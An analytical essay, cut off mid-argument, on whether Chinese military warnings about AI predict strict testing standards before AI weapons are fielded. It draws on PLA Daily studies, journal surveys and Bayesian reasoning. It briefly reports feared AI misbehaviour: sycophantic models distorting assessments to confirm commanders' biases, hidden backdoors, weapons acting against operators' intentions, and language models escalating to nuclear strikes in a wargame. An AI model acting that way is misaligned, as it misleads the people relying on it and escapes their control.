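# Whether Chinese military warnings about AI predict the standards for fielding AI weapons

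## The question and the institutions behind it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces. It answers to the Chinese Communist Party through the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body chaired by Xi Jinping. Since 2017, Xi has pressed the PLA to adopt artificial intelligence quickly. Over the same period, Chinese officers, defence engineers and the military's own newspaper, PLA Daily, have repeatedly published warnings that AI weapons are unreliable, hard to test and unsafe without a human in charge. Foreign governments deciding how fast to build their own AI weapons have a practical reason to ask whether these warnings mean the PLA will test such weapons strictly before giving them to its troops.

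The two messages often appear within weeks of each other. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reported that on 30 July 2026 Xi told the party's Politburo that the PLA should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies. Seven weeks earlier, according to Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (2026), PLA Daily had carried a call for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. In late November a signed PLA Daily commentary by Zhang Xicheng, *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentization track", 2026), compared preparing for AI-driven war to a quiz question that goes to whoever hits the buzzer first. The emphasis had swung back by early December, when PLA Daily's *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (2026), an article on how commanders should meet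 the challenge of algorithms, said that human wisdom is irreplaceable in decisions about war and that people bear the ultimate responsibility.

The Chinese military has continued to express caution about AI alongside its enthusiasm. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles by keyword. Articles asserting that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. All articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so a good part of the increase comes from the newspaper printing more about AI.

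### Who commands, who studies and who builds

The CMC, which commands the PLA and issues its regulations, is nearly empty. By Lim's count, five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 are gone, including Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two people at the top with substantial operational experience. The defence ministry announced investigations of both in January 2026. The only general left beside Xi is Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection (the party's internal policing) and has never commanded troops in the field. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that the party raised Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo in October. Any general rule on AI weapons would need the authority of Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who would probably rely on staff and research institutes for the technical substance.

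The Joint Staff Department plans operations. The Political Work Department handles ideology and personnel, and supervises PLA Daily. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission promotes new technology, and the Academy of Military Science has orders to combine it with new ways of fighting. The PLA also runs universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology and the Army Engineering University. Not all of their staff write sceptically about AI. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, argued in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should draw up optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to Syzov's (2026) report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

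The institutions outside the uniformed services are the civilian universities that work closely with the military, above all a group known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", and the state arms companies. Some of the warnings come from engineers at these companies, which also have products to sell. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) carefully referred to systems "described or advertised" as autonomous or intelligentized, and found that these had so far built on China's existing strengths in unmanned systems and missiles.

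"Intelligentized" comes from intelligentization (智能化), the PLA's term for the third stage of its modernization. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) describes all three stages. Mechanization supplies modern platforms, informatization links them to networks, and intelligentization adds AI, big data and other emerging technologies. In 2020 Beijing decided to pursue all three at once, with a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, and Xi wants modernization basically complete by 2035. Chinese analysts hope AI will let the PLA pass the United States, or "overtake on the curve", and *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) ranks intelligentization among the top priorities of Xi and the CMC. But Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found no official guidance on what intelligentized warfare consists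 of, and thinks the vagueness is deliberate. Officials can therefore meet the goal with very different machines, and the term implies no particular test that those machines must pass.

### Which texts commit anyone

Specialists grade Chinese military texts by their authority, while foreign commentary tends to attribute any such text to "China". The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) presents a ranking drawn from the scholars Miller and Swaine, whose rule is that the higher the issuer's rank in the hierarchy, the more authority a comment has. They had foreign policy toward the United States in mind, but 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* argues that the rule applies broadly, and it extends to military AI with little difficulty.

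CMC regulations and orders rank first because they are the only texts here that bind officers. A regulation that requires certain trials before acceptance commits the PLA to them, at least on paper.

Speeches by top leaders come next. They commit the institution to a direction that lower-ranking authors can be expected to follow, but they rarely contain anything a tester could measure. The stock formulas that Blasko (2019) collected in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities* belong in the same tier. The "Five Incapables" of 2015, for instance, lists five basic tasks of command that some officers cannot perform. CMC chairmen have often lent their names to such formulas, and Blasko thinks that senior leaders probably agree on them after staff work in several departments. A complaint with that backing carries far more weight than the same complaint from a lecturer. Even so,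 CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cautions that high-level plans are poor guides to how AI develops in practice and that critics may dismiss public statements from Beijing as cheap talk, meaning statements that can be made insincerely without penalty.

Official texts for foreigners may reveal little about internal practice, even when a high-ranking body issues them. The State Council Information Office, a government publicity body, edits and publishes the defence white papers, as Chang pointed out in a guest post for the maritime security site CIMSEC; many readers wrongly credit the defence ministry. Blasko found none of the PLA's harsh general self-assessments in any white paper. At a December 2026 seminar in Zhuhai, the air force told representatives of more than 30 countries that it favoured the "peaceful development" of unmanned intelligent technologies, according to Xinhua's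 *Chinese Air Force calls for peaceful development of unmanned intelligence* (2026). Such statements commit China's diplomats to a position but do not oblige weapons testers to reject a drone.

PLA Daily, the CMC's organ, needs more careful reading because it prints texts of several ranks. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) found no outside body that could overrule the military's political authorities on the newspaper's contents. Under Miller and Swaine's rule, an editorial in the newspaper's own name represents the CMC, much as one in People's Daily represents the party's Central Committee. Unsigned or pen-name staff commentary ranks a little lower, and an article under a real person's name, such as Zhang Xicheng's, ranks lower still. Lim observes that nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization, and concludes that the repeated line on human command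 is evidence of institutional commitment, though not of sincerity. That seems right for a line the newspaper has repeated for eight years. But PLA Daily printed more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical pieces in 2025, about seven a day, and Lim's conclusion is too strong for any single one of them, because permission to publish carries much less weight than an order.

Texts for professional readers rank below the newspaper. The Academy of Military Science produces *The Science of Military Strategy* for the defence establishment and the political leadership. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy*, the academy neither makes technical assessments of Chinese capabilities nor announces policy, so its book can inform a policy decision but is not itself one. Journal papers represent only their authors' views. Bresnick read 130 of them from 2020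 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles to military AI, and judged that authors writing in Chinese for Chinese specialists were unlikely to misdescribe the technology on purpose. He did not claim that any of them had influence, and noted that many could not know the state of secret programmes. Because influence varies among Chinese scholars, Wuthnow, Ji and Gilroy's *A Methodology for Evaluating Chinese Academic Publications* (2021) sets out a procedure for identifying those whose work visibly reaches policymakers.

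The more authoritative sources thus give less detail. Bresnick's authors name weak military standards and poor test and evaluation (T&E) as specific Chinese problems, but they cannot impose rules on anyone. T&E is the trials and analysis used to decide whether a system works well enough to accept. Xi, who can impose rules on everybody, gave it a single clause in July.

### What a fielding standard is

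A fielding standard is the evidence of performance, safety and control that a military in practice demands before a system goes to units. Take an imaginary drone that recognises armoured vehicles and attacks them. Its standard might have these parts:

- The drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one no more than once in 1,000 encounters.
- It keeps to that rate by day and at dusk, in haze, at ranges up to two kilometres and under enemy jamming.
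- An operator sees each target and approves each strike, and the drone breaks off if it loses the link.

The amount of evidence required is also part of the standard. A drone that errs once in 1,000 encounters will get through 100 trials without a mistake about nine times in ten, but a much worse drone will often do so too. To be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is no higher than one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without an error, because a drone with that rate would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). After 100 trials without an error, they can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent. Two armies could therefore set the same maximum error rate while one requires thirty times as many trials as the other. Dusk, haze and jamming each require more trials, since a good record at noon proves little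 about performance in any of them.

The definition says "in practice" because the written rule and the real threshold can differ. A regulation may call for 3,000 trials while a commander with a deadline accepts the drone after 100. It can also go the other way: an acceptance board may turn away weapons that no rule forbids. Where the two part company, the fielding standard is what the board or the commander actually did. (Chinese rules for testing and accepting weapons do exist, and their text settles only the written half.)

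A military can also be strict about effectiveness and lax about safety or human control. If the imaginary drone finds 98 tanks in 100, it may pass any reasonable test of effectiveness and still attack too many lorries full of refugees. If it never errs but fires without human approval, it fails on control alone. The categories overlap, since a drone that attacks its own side's tanks is both unsafe and ineffective. An army that cares only about winning has good reason to test for that, but less reason to test how often the drone attacks refugees.

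Xi's July remarks show why the difference matters. In the English version, Xi calls for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". The Chinese text from Xinhua has 搞好实战化检验评估, which is closer to "do a good job of combat-realistic testing and assessment"; the translator added "rigorous". In both versions, combat capability is the criterion for judging military modernization. Xi is calling for weapons that work in war, and the call includes nothing about civilians or who approves a strike. Zhang Xicheng similarly demands that systems leave the laboratory and the display stand and be proven against an opponent in realistic training. Such training may well expose a bad weapon, but if it happens after units have received the weapon, it comes too late to count toward the fielding standard.

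### Three readings, and what "predict" means

Cautionary writing here means published Chinese military or defence-industry text that warns of these weaknesses in AI. There are three main readings of it. The restraint reading is that the warnings express a real institutional concern that will hold back weapons that are not ready. The signaling reading is that they are meant to shape what foreign governments and publics believe. The advocacy reading is that they serve their authors' interests inside the Chinese system, above all in funding.

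The warnings predict strict standards if strict standards are more likely given the warnings than without them. The warnings need not cause the standards or make them more likely than not. The test is how probable the warnings would be if the PLA's standards were strict, compared with how probable they would be if the standards were lax. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the prior odds of strict standards by it gives the new odds.

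Suppose an analyst initially gives strict standards a 30 per cent chance, or odds of 3 to 7 (all numbers here are invented). If a PLA with strict standards would publish such warnings with probability 0.9 and one with lax standards would do so with probability 0.3, the warnings are three times as likely under strict standards, so the odds become 9 to 7 and the chance rises to about 56 per cent. If a lax PLA would publish them with probability 0.6, the chance rises only to about 39 per cent. If a lax PLA would publish them as readily as a strict one, the estimate should stay at 30 per cent, however many warnings there are and however alarming they sound.

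The ratio should be well above one if the warnings reflect restraint, but close to one if signaling or advocacy fully explains them, because a lax military can have diplomats to help and institutes to fund just as a strict one can. The explanation may also differ between texts, such as the air force's remarks to foreign officers in Zhuhai and an engineer's paper in a Chinese technical journal.

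## What the warnings say and who writes them

The fullest evidence of Chinese military caution about AI comes from two studies. Bresnick read academic and technical journals for CSET, and Lim searched PLA Daily by keyword. The journal writers discuss technical failures in some detail, while the newspaper's writers more often discuss who should be in charge.

### Papers by officers, engineers and academics

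People in the United States kept telling Sam Bresnick that China cared less about the risks of AI and would cut corners on testing to catch up. Nobody could support this with an official Chinese document or authoritative scholarship, he recalled in McBrien, Bresnick and Patja's *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (2024), a podcast for the national security site Lawfare. So he spent about six months reading what Chinese specialists had written.

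He began with about 250 papers published from January 2020 to December 2022 in China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a database of Chinese academic work. Their titles or abstracts contained both a term for AI or machine learning and a term for weapons or deterrence. He discarded the irrelevant papers and read the remaining 130 in full. More than half of those, 71, did not discuss obstacles to military AI, so his findings come from the other 59.

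PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 papers, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight give no affiliation, two come from companies without clear defence links and one comes from researchers at Chinese ministries. The National University of Defense Technology is the most common affiliation. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the arms industry or other government bodies. Most of these authors have inside knowledge of the defence sector, though nothing suggests that they decide which weapons to accept.

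Bresnick's search terms probably affected what he found. Six of his seven keyword pairs concern deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability (roughly, a situation in which neither side gains by striking first). Such a search is more likely to find papers about escalation, and most of the authors he cites do worry that new technologies will encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races. A search on maintenance or supply would presumably have found papers with fewer such warnings.

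He gives more examples of poor explainability than of any other fault in the technology itself. A system is explainable if people can work out why it produced a given answer. One author called poor explainability a main bottleneck for AI, and another warned of the risks of using unexplainable algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Others doubted that humans could keep complete control of AI systems, or wanted military use restricted for that reason. Authors also feared that unreliable AI weapons might make war between great powers more likely. They also described adversarial samples, which are inputs that an enemy designs to make a neural network err.

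They traced much of this to data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. A network trained on such data may perform well in exercises but badly in a war.

The passages on standards and testing bear most directly on fielding. Authors wrote that standards for intelligent weapons were at an early stage and that developers of unmanned boats and submarines lacked robust ones. They pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Trials are also expensive and sometimes dangerous, and testers have trouble measuring how intelligent a system is. But Bresnick found more detail on how to build a testing regime than on the faults of the existing one. Authors asked for standard datasets for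 testing AI-enabled missiles, better simulation methods and dedicated sites for unmanned equipment. Some wanted every manufacturer to test its own component rigorously before anyone linked the components into a larger system.

Taken literally, these complaints are evidence that Chinese standards were weak in 2020–22. They also show that some specialists wanted stricter standards, but that is a reason to expect improvement only if someone with authority agreed. They don't show what acceptance boards were doing in the meantime. A board without a proper standard might be unable to judge a weapon, and either refuse it or approve it as a result.

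The authors have a limited view of secret programmes, and Bresnick cautions that self-censorship or state censorship may have skewed the sample. He left out problems with personnel and operational concepts. He also counted a recommendation as a sign that its author saw a weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career.

### After ChatGPT

Bresnick's sample ends a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it predates military use of the large language models behind such chatbots. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties, along with news reports and officers' public statements.

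These authors still worried about the shortage of realistic data, but newer systems also raised new concerns. Many PLA researchers wrote about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model produces as fluently as true ones. Others feared hidden backdoors in software, or machine errors so unlike human ones that an operator would not think to look for them. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that because a model cannot take responsibility, officers have to ask it suitable questions, understand its limits and settle beforehand who is accountable. Researchers at the PLA's Army Research Institute drew up a framework for rating the vulnerability of different military AI systems, which at least resembles something a tester could use.

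Wang and colleagues found little attention to uncontrolled AI or to escalation, both major concerns in the papers Bresnick reviewed. Chinese specialists may have become less concerned, but the difference could also come from the samples. Bresnick searched for papers on deterrence and nuclear weapons, while the later articles dealt largely with logistics and with kill chains, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. Neither study can therefore show what share of Chinese military writing on AI expresses concern about losing control.

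### How often PLA Daily insists on the commander

Lim searched the full text of PLA Daily from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander and not a machine. Typical wording was "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person has to approve the machine's action. Lim sorted the articles by combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, and no one checked every result. An article that merely explains the difference between humans in the loop and out of it might therefore be counted, so Lim treats the figures as a measure of how often the newspaper uses a certain framing.

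To allow for the growth in AI coverage, the percentages below are shares of all articles that mention AI.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority | 45 (4.7%) | 153 (6.1%) | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to data quality or training data | 9 (0.9%) | 77 (3.1%) | 8.6-fold |

PLA Daily has steadily insisted on the commander's final authority without becoming much more insistent. If the share of articles on final authority had stayed at 4.7 per cent, the newspaper would have printed about 117 of them in 2025. About 72 of the 108 additional articles therefore reflect the growth in AI coverage, and only 36 reflect a greater tendency to insist on the commander. Even 36 may be too high, because Lim reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and writers would naturally bring up the commander's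 authority in those. Relative to the number of those articles, the assertion became only about an eighth more common, and because "roughly tripled" is rounded, there may have been almost no change.

Attention to data has changed much more. Some of these articles warn that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others describe a "high score, low ability" trap, in which a system trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluation and poorly afterwards. Not every article on data is a warning, so the 8.6-fold rise overstates the growth in caution by some unknown amount. The newspaper's frankness also has a limit. Using several phrasings, Lim searched for an article connecting bad training data to officers who inflate their reports for fear of a purge, and found none.

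Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found a similar range of worries by reading articles instead of counting phrases. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he went through all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 of which mentioned AI. Many of those warned of unmanned weapons acting against their operators' intentions, of biased training data, or of operations moving faster than political leaders can decide, though Takagi does not say how many. He also reports one forecast, at odds with the usual position, that military decision-making would pass through three phases, with AI dominating battlefield decisions in the last. The newspaper's editors evidently allow some speculation about machines in charge, at least when it concerns the future.

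### Four kinds of warning

The warnings fall into four kinds, though a single article often contains more than one. Each kind would require something different of a tester, and the last column of the table lists what a fielding standard would need to address it.

| The fear | An example | What a standard would need |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon will not work | It fails under jamming or on unfamiliar data | Enough trials in each condition, against an active opponent |
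| It will escape control | It fires against its operator's intentions | Proof that an operator can stop it, and limits on where it may be used |
| It will break the law | It kills civilians indiscriminately | Trials with civilians present in the scenario, and a legal review |
| It will weaken command | Officers defer to software that misleads them | Trials with real officers, including bad plans that the software ought to criticize |

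Complaints about data, sensors and reliability mostly belong in the first row. They are consistent with Xi's call for weapons that work in war. Both the complaints and Xi's call give more reason to expect tests of effectiveness than tests of how a weapon behaves around civilians.

The boldest discussion of loss of control is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), which PLA Daily published on 21 January 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI on a par with human intelligence. Both authors belong to the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They see a dilemma for commanders, because denying AGI the authority to fire greatly reduces its deterrent effect, while granting that authority places human lives in the hands of machines. They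 also think immature AGI weapons will probably reach the battlefield, because some countries will lag behind others technologically. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one, and a wargaming study in which language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture.

They do not resolve the dilemma. They write that AI "must remain subject to human control", but they do not describe what an operator would have to be able to do, or how anyone would check it. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up in later PLA writing, which turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's language models. An eminent author can evidently publish such a warning without prompting much discussion of how to act on it.

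Warnings about the law can be just as general. In *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*, Dang reported on a July 2025 PLA Daily analysis by Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang, whose affiliations the newspaper did not give. They wrote that widespread use of humanoid robots in war could lead to "indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", followed by legal charges and moral condemnation. They called for ethical and legal research, and objected that such robots violate the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction rule that a robot may not injure a human being. That objection would rule out every armed robot, which the writers and editors are unlikely to have intended.

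In the same month, PLA Daily argued that humanoid robots could in time move from supporting roles "toward primary combat", according to Baptista, who reviewed more than 100 documents on military humanoids for Reuters. The newspaper also discussed how a robot might receive permission to fire on a living target that a human had verified. Engineers could at least build and test such a rule, because it requires a person to check the target before the robot fires. Technical researchers have sometimes left such rules out of their work. In August 2025 a team at the National University of Defense Technology's test centre in Xi'an modelled an urban assault force that included humanoids and robot dogs, but did not specify rules of engagement or how the robots would deal with civilians.

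### The commander and the machine

The fear PLA Daily has developed most fully is that AI will weaken command. Its writers argue that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. They make this argument overwhelmingly in operational terms. By Lim's count, references to commanders, battlefields and the chain of command outnumber references to party control by well over 20 to one. In the PLA, operational command and party control are hard to separate, and an officer defending the commander's role may also be defending the standing of officers.

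An article from New Year's Eve 2024, quoted at some length in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, makes the usual argument. It says that AI works within the boundaries of its algorithms and cannot reflect on its actions or answer for them, while a human commander can improvise and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. The article therefore recommends that "humans plan and AI executes", with machines analysing data and suggesting options while commanders make the final decisions. It also argues that human judgment protects the force against errors from AI's "black-box nature", meaning reasoning that nobody can inspect.

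This leaves a weapons tester with much to settle. Suppose a commander orders a group of drones to destroy the armoured vehicles in a valley, and the drones choose which ones to hit. That may be acceptable under "humans plan and AI executes", because the commander made the plan, but it probably isn't if a human must make every final decision. The article also gives no figure for how reliable the AI must be. Its reasoning could even lower the standard, because an official who trusts commanders to catch the AI's mistakes may see less need to find them before the system reaches units. A military could then insist on human command as a substitute for thorough testing.

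The June 2026 PLA Daily article on sycophancy undermines that division of labour. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter a user's biases, arises partly because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like agreement. As Liu reports, the article warned that a sycophantic model could confirm a choice the user had already made by distorting its assessment and ignoring the alternatives. The resulting "information cocoon" would make miscalculation, losses and collateral damage more likely. The article placed the danger in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming, where generative AI was being adopted quickly.

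If that is right, a human with the final say is a poor safeguard. A colonel who already favours a night river crossing could ask the software about it, receive a confident assessment in favour, and approve the plan with a clear conscience. A tester could check for this by giving the software the same intelligence twice, once with a user who favours the crossing and once with a user who opposes it, and comparing the assessments. Of the newspaper's warnings described here, this one comes closest to implying a specific test. But it applies to decision support systems, which propose options to commanders, and has little bearing on whether a drone can recognize a tank.

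### Whose weapons the authors mean

Some of the texts that foreign readers treat as evidence of Chinese caution are about American AI. In March 2026 PLA Daily reported the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin's answer to a question about reports that the US military wanted unrestricted use of AI and had used it against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang said that letting algorithms control life and death would erode the ethical restraints on war. Wang and colleagues quote Shi Haiming and co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology, who warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for intervention by "an individual hegemonic country". One of the PLA's official social media accounts also attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI.

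An author can hold all of these views and still want China to field its own autonomous weapons immediately. Fear of American weapons may even make that seem the natural response. Such texts commit the PLA to very little about its own testing, though a double standard might embarrass it. Complaints about paper records at the Dalian Naval Academy are better evidence because they concern a fault in China's own forces.

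### What the authors want

Hardly any of these authors want China to do without AI weapons. Bresnick judged that those he read appeared to favour developing them despite the risks, because success would give the PLA its best chance of winning. The papers also propose remedies for most of the faults they describe, such as small-sample learning for scarce data, stronger networks for jammed drones and new standards for incompatible equipment. Bresnick read 59 papers on the obstacles, but reported only that at least one expert explicitly urged caution in applying military AI.

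The same holds in writing for the troops. *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) explained what AI can and cannot do to readers of People's Navy, the navy's newspaper. The article was part of a series meant to help naval personnel understand Xi's call to speed up the development of unmanned intelligent forces. Teaching sailors the limits of a system serves adoption, since they will presumably use it better. Despite their alarm, Rong and Hu end by telling readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious. By April 2026, a PLA commentary on the Iran war was describing the embrace of AI as inevitable, according to *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026).

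Takagi asked why the Chinese military keeps pursuing AI when it knows the problems so well, and found that the military's theorists expect AI to create new forms of war in which many of the old problems no longer matter. They compare the situation to London in the early twentieth century, where the dung of 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until motor cars replaced the horses. The analogy is a poor guide for testers because it encourages them to hope that the next generation of machines will remove present faults. Some problems, such as the difficulty of testing a weapon in every situation it may meet, are likely to get worse as the machines take on more tasks.

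Chinese military writing on humanoid robots combines warnings with enthusiasm. In August 2026, two days after the World Humanoid Robot Games in China, PLA Daily urged researchers to move the technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster. In November 2025, Wang Yonghua, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science, had written that humanoids still had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. According to Baptista, Wang thought their widespread military use would require technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and industrial-scale production. Once those conditions were met, Wang wrote, "humanoid robots will stream onto the battlefield". None of these conditions concerns the law or human control.

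## The case that the warnings show real restraint

Chinese officers and engineers can want AI weapons and still refuse bad ones. The restraint reading needs little more than that. It doesn't require the PLA to have moral objections to autonomous weapons, or its writers to want fewer of them. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The people who write the warnings know the technology well enough to see its faults.
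2. An unreliable weapon harms the force that uses it, so even an army that cares only about winning has a reason to keep it out of service.
3. The Communist Party depends on the army to stay in power and cannot tolerate weapons that act without orders.
4. The military has repeated the warnings for years in a newspaper it controls, and has not withdrawn them.

If all four hold, the PLA will probably wait to field AI weapons until trials show that they work and that commanders can control them. The argument is attractive because it relies heavily on self-interest.

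### An army that criticizes itself in print

Some of the best support for this reading comes from writing that is not about AI. In *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts* (2019), Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing, explains how the PLA criticizes itself. After every major exercise, units list what went well and what went badly and send the results up the chain of command to the CMC. Some of this stays secret, but the official media publish much of the rest, mostly in Chinese, and troops study the articles in compulsory political sessions. In his longer testimony, Blasko explains the practice through a theory that PLA communists know from Hegel, in which successes are the thesis, problems are the antithesis, and merging them produces progress before the process starts again. The official media therefore publish bad news so that the force can correct itself.

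The top leadership also approves stock phrases that generalize complaints from individual units. Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard studied five of these phrases, counting the PLA Daily articles that used them through the end of 2018.

| Formula | Year | The complaint | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Incompatibles | 2006 | The PLA is not modern enough to win a local war, or capable enough for its other missions | 120 |
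| Two Inabilities | 2013 (revived) | The PLA cannot fight a modern war well enough, and its officers cannot command one well enough | 169 |
| Two Big Gaps | 2013 | The PLA is far behind the needs of national security and the best foreign militaries | 78 |
| Three Whethers | 2014 | The PLA may not stay loyal, win when called upon or have competent commanders | 27 |
| Five Incapables | 2015 | Some officers cannot perform five basic tasks of command | 163 |

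Many articles contain more than one formula, so the total of 557 overstates the number of separate articles. Even so, the criticism is hard to dismiss as one officer's complaint, because the military's own newspaper prints it scores of times and commanders cite it as the reason for exercises and courses.

The Pentagon came to a similar view in its 2023 report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*. As the Taipei Times quoted it, the report judged that Beijing's self-assessments "represent genuine anxieties" among its leaders about whether the PLA is ready for real combat. This may not independently confirm Blasko's view. The report's passage on readiness cites PLA media for the Five Incapables and adds the opinion of an unnamed outside expert. The Pentagon may have had secret intelligence too, but its published reasoning is much the same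 as Blasko's.

None of the five formulas mentions AI, but they suggest that when the PLA publishes a complaint about itself for years, its leaders usually mean it, which makes it more likely that they mean the complaints about AI. But the Pentagon also expected the shortcomings to "guide and accelerate" modernization across the force. This is a problem for the restraint reading, because leaders who sincerely worry that the PLA is behind may want new weapons sooner. A defender of the reading could reply that "guide" matters as much as "accelerate", since an army that knows its data are poor might improve the data before it buys more drones. That is possible, but the Pentagon's judgment is no better evidence for this than for the simpler idea that an army worried about being behind will hurry to field new weapons.

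Another difficulty is that much of the self-criticism concerns units that already have their equipment. In 2018 a battalion with the PLA's newest tank, the Type 99A, lost a training exercise, and its commander explained that the unit had studied only what older tanks could do. Blasko and Gunnell's *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, a chapter in Frohman and Rausch's *The PLA in a Complex Security Environment* (2025), cites a 2022 complaint that some weapons lacked standard lesson plans and manuals, so leaders improvised. Neither case shows that the PLA accepted a defective weapon, since troops can misuse a good one. But in both, weapons reached the troops before they had been properly prepared to use them. If human judgment is supposed to make an AI weapon safe, that preparation ought to be part of the fielding standard.

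The practice has also led to cheating. Once officers understood that their superiors wanted them to find problems, some units began finding them for show, often the same ones as in earlier training. PLA writers have criticized this "problem show" since 2015, but Blasko and Gunnell found that it persisted in 2023, with some units listing many weaknesses at the start of training and making much less effort to correct them. The shortage of combat data, which writers on military AI often mention, could be partly a complaint of this kind. The shortage is real, but it is also safe to mention because no officer is to blame for four decades of peace.

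### What repetition establishes

Lim takes PLA Daily's line on human command as evidence of commitment, not sincerity. The articles cannot show what individual officers believe, but they show that the institution authorized and endorsed this position and declined to revise it as its enthusiasm for AI grew.

A commitment can restrain people who don't believe in it. Suppose every member of an acceptance board privately thinks that drones should choose their own targets. After eight years of articles on the principle that the commander decides, approving a drone that leaves the commander out would still be risky for them, because a rival could accuse them of defying the CMC's own newspaper. Without that published position, even a board that sincerely believed in the principle might give in to a general who wanted the drone fielded quickly.

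The persistence of the warnings also matters because the PLA sometimes stops repeating a message. Blasko and Gunnell noticed that PLA Daily seemed to be using the self-critical formulas less often by 2023. But the articles on the commander's authority that Lim counted at least kept pace with the growth in coverage of AI, so someone has evidently continued to approve them.

However, the commitment covers only the control part of a fielding standard, and the PLA could keep it with little real oversight. An officer who has four seconds to approve each target on a screen technically makes every final decision. PLA Daily also discusses letting commanders delegate limited autonomy to a machine while keeping the authority to intervene. That requirement is looser than approving each strike, and an officer who meets it can still claim to be in command.

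### Whether the authors matter

The technical papers come from people with the expertise that the argument requires, at least for unclassified technology. It is much less certain that anyone listens to them, and Bresnick does not claim that anyone does. An engineer at a missile institute can be right about adversarial samples but have no say in whether the missile enters service.

Some of the newspaper's authors stand higher. Rong and Hu, who wrote *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, work at the college of the National Defense University that trains the military's most senior commanders. Xi personally signed the order awarding Hu a merit citation, and by 2020 Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform. Scholars at the university may also have shaped policy in the past. In December 2017 three of them published a study on combining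 civilian and military development, and its language was so close to that of national policy that the US Department of Defense thought they might have helped to draft the strategy. (They might equally have been copying it.)

This makes it plausible that a warning from Hu reaches people with power, although teaching generals is very different from approving drones. A stronger argument for the restraint reading doesn't require the authors to have any influence. If engineers and officers across many institutes share a worry, those on acceptance boards probably share it too, because they studied at the same universities and read the same journals. The papers would then be a sample of professional opinion, and could predict strict standards without causing them, much as a poll can predict an election. This argument holds only if the boards are free to act on their opinion, and nothing in the papers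 shows that they are.

### Why a worried army might still field the weapon

The most persuasive part of the argument is that unreliable weapons hurt their owners. The papers Bresnick reviewed warn that an untrustworthy system may fire on its own side or escalate a war when nobody intended it, and that soldiers who distrust a system may use it badly or not at all. An army that buys 1,000 drones and then finds that its troops won't launch them has wasted money it could have saved by testing the drones first.

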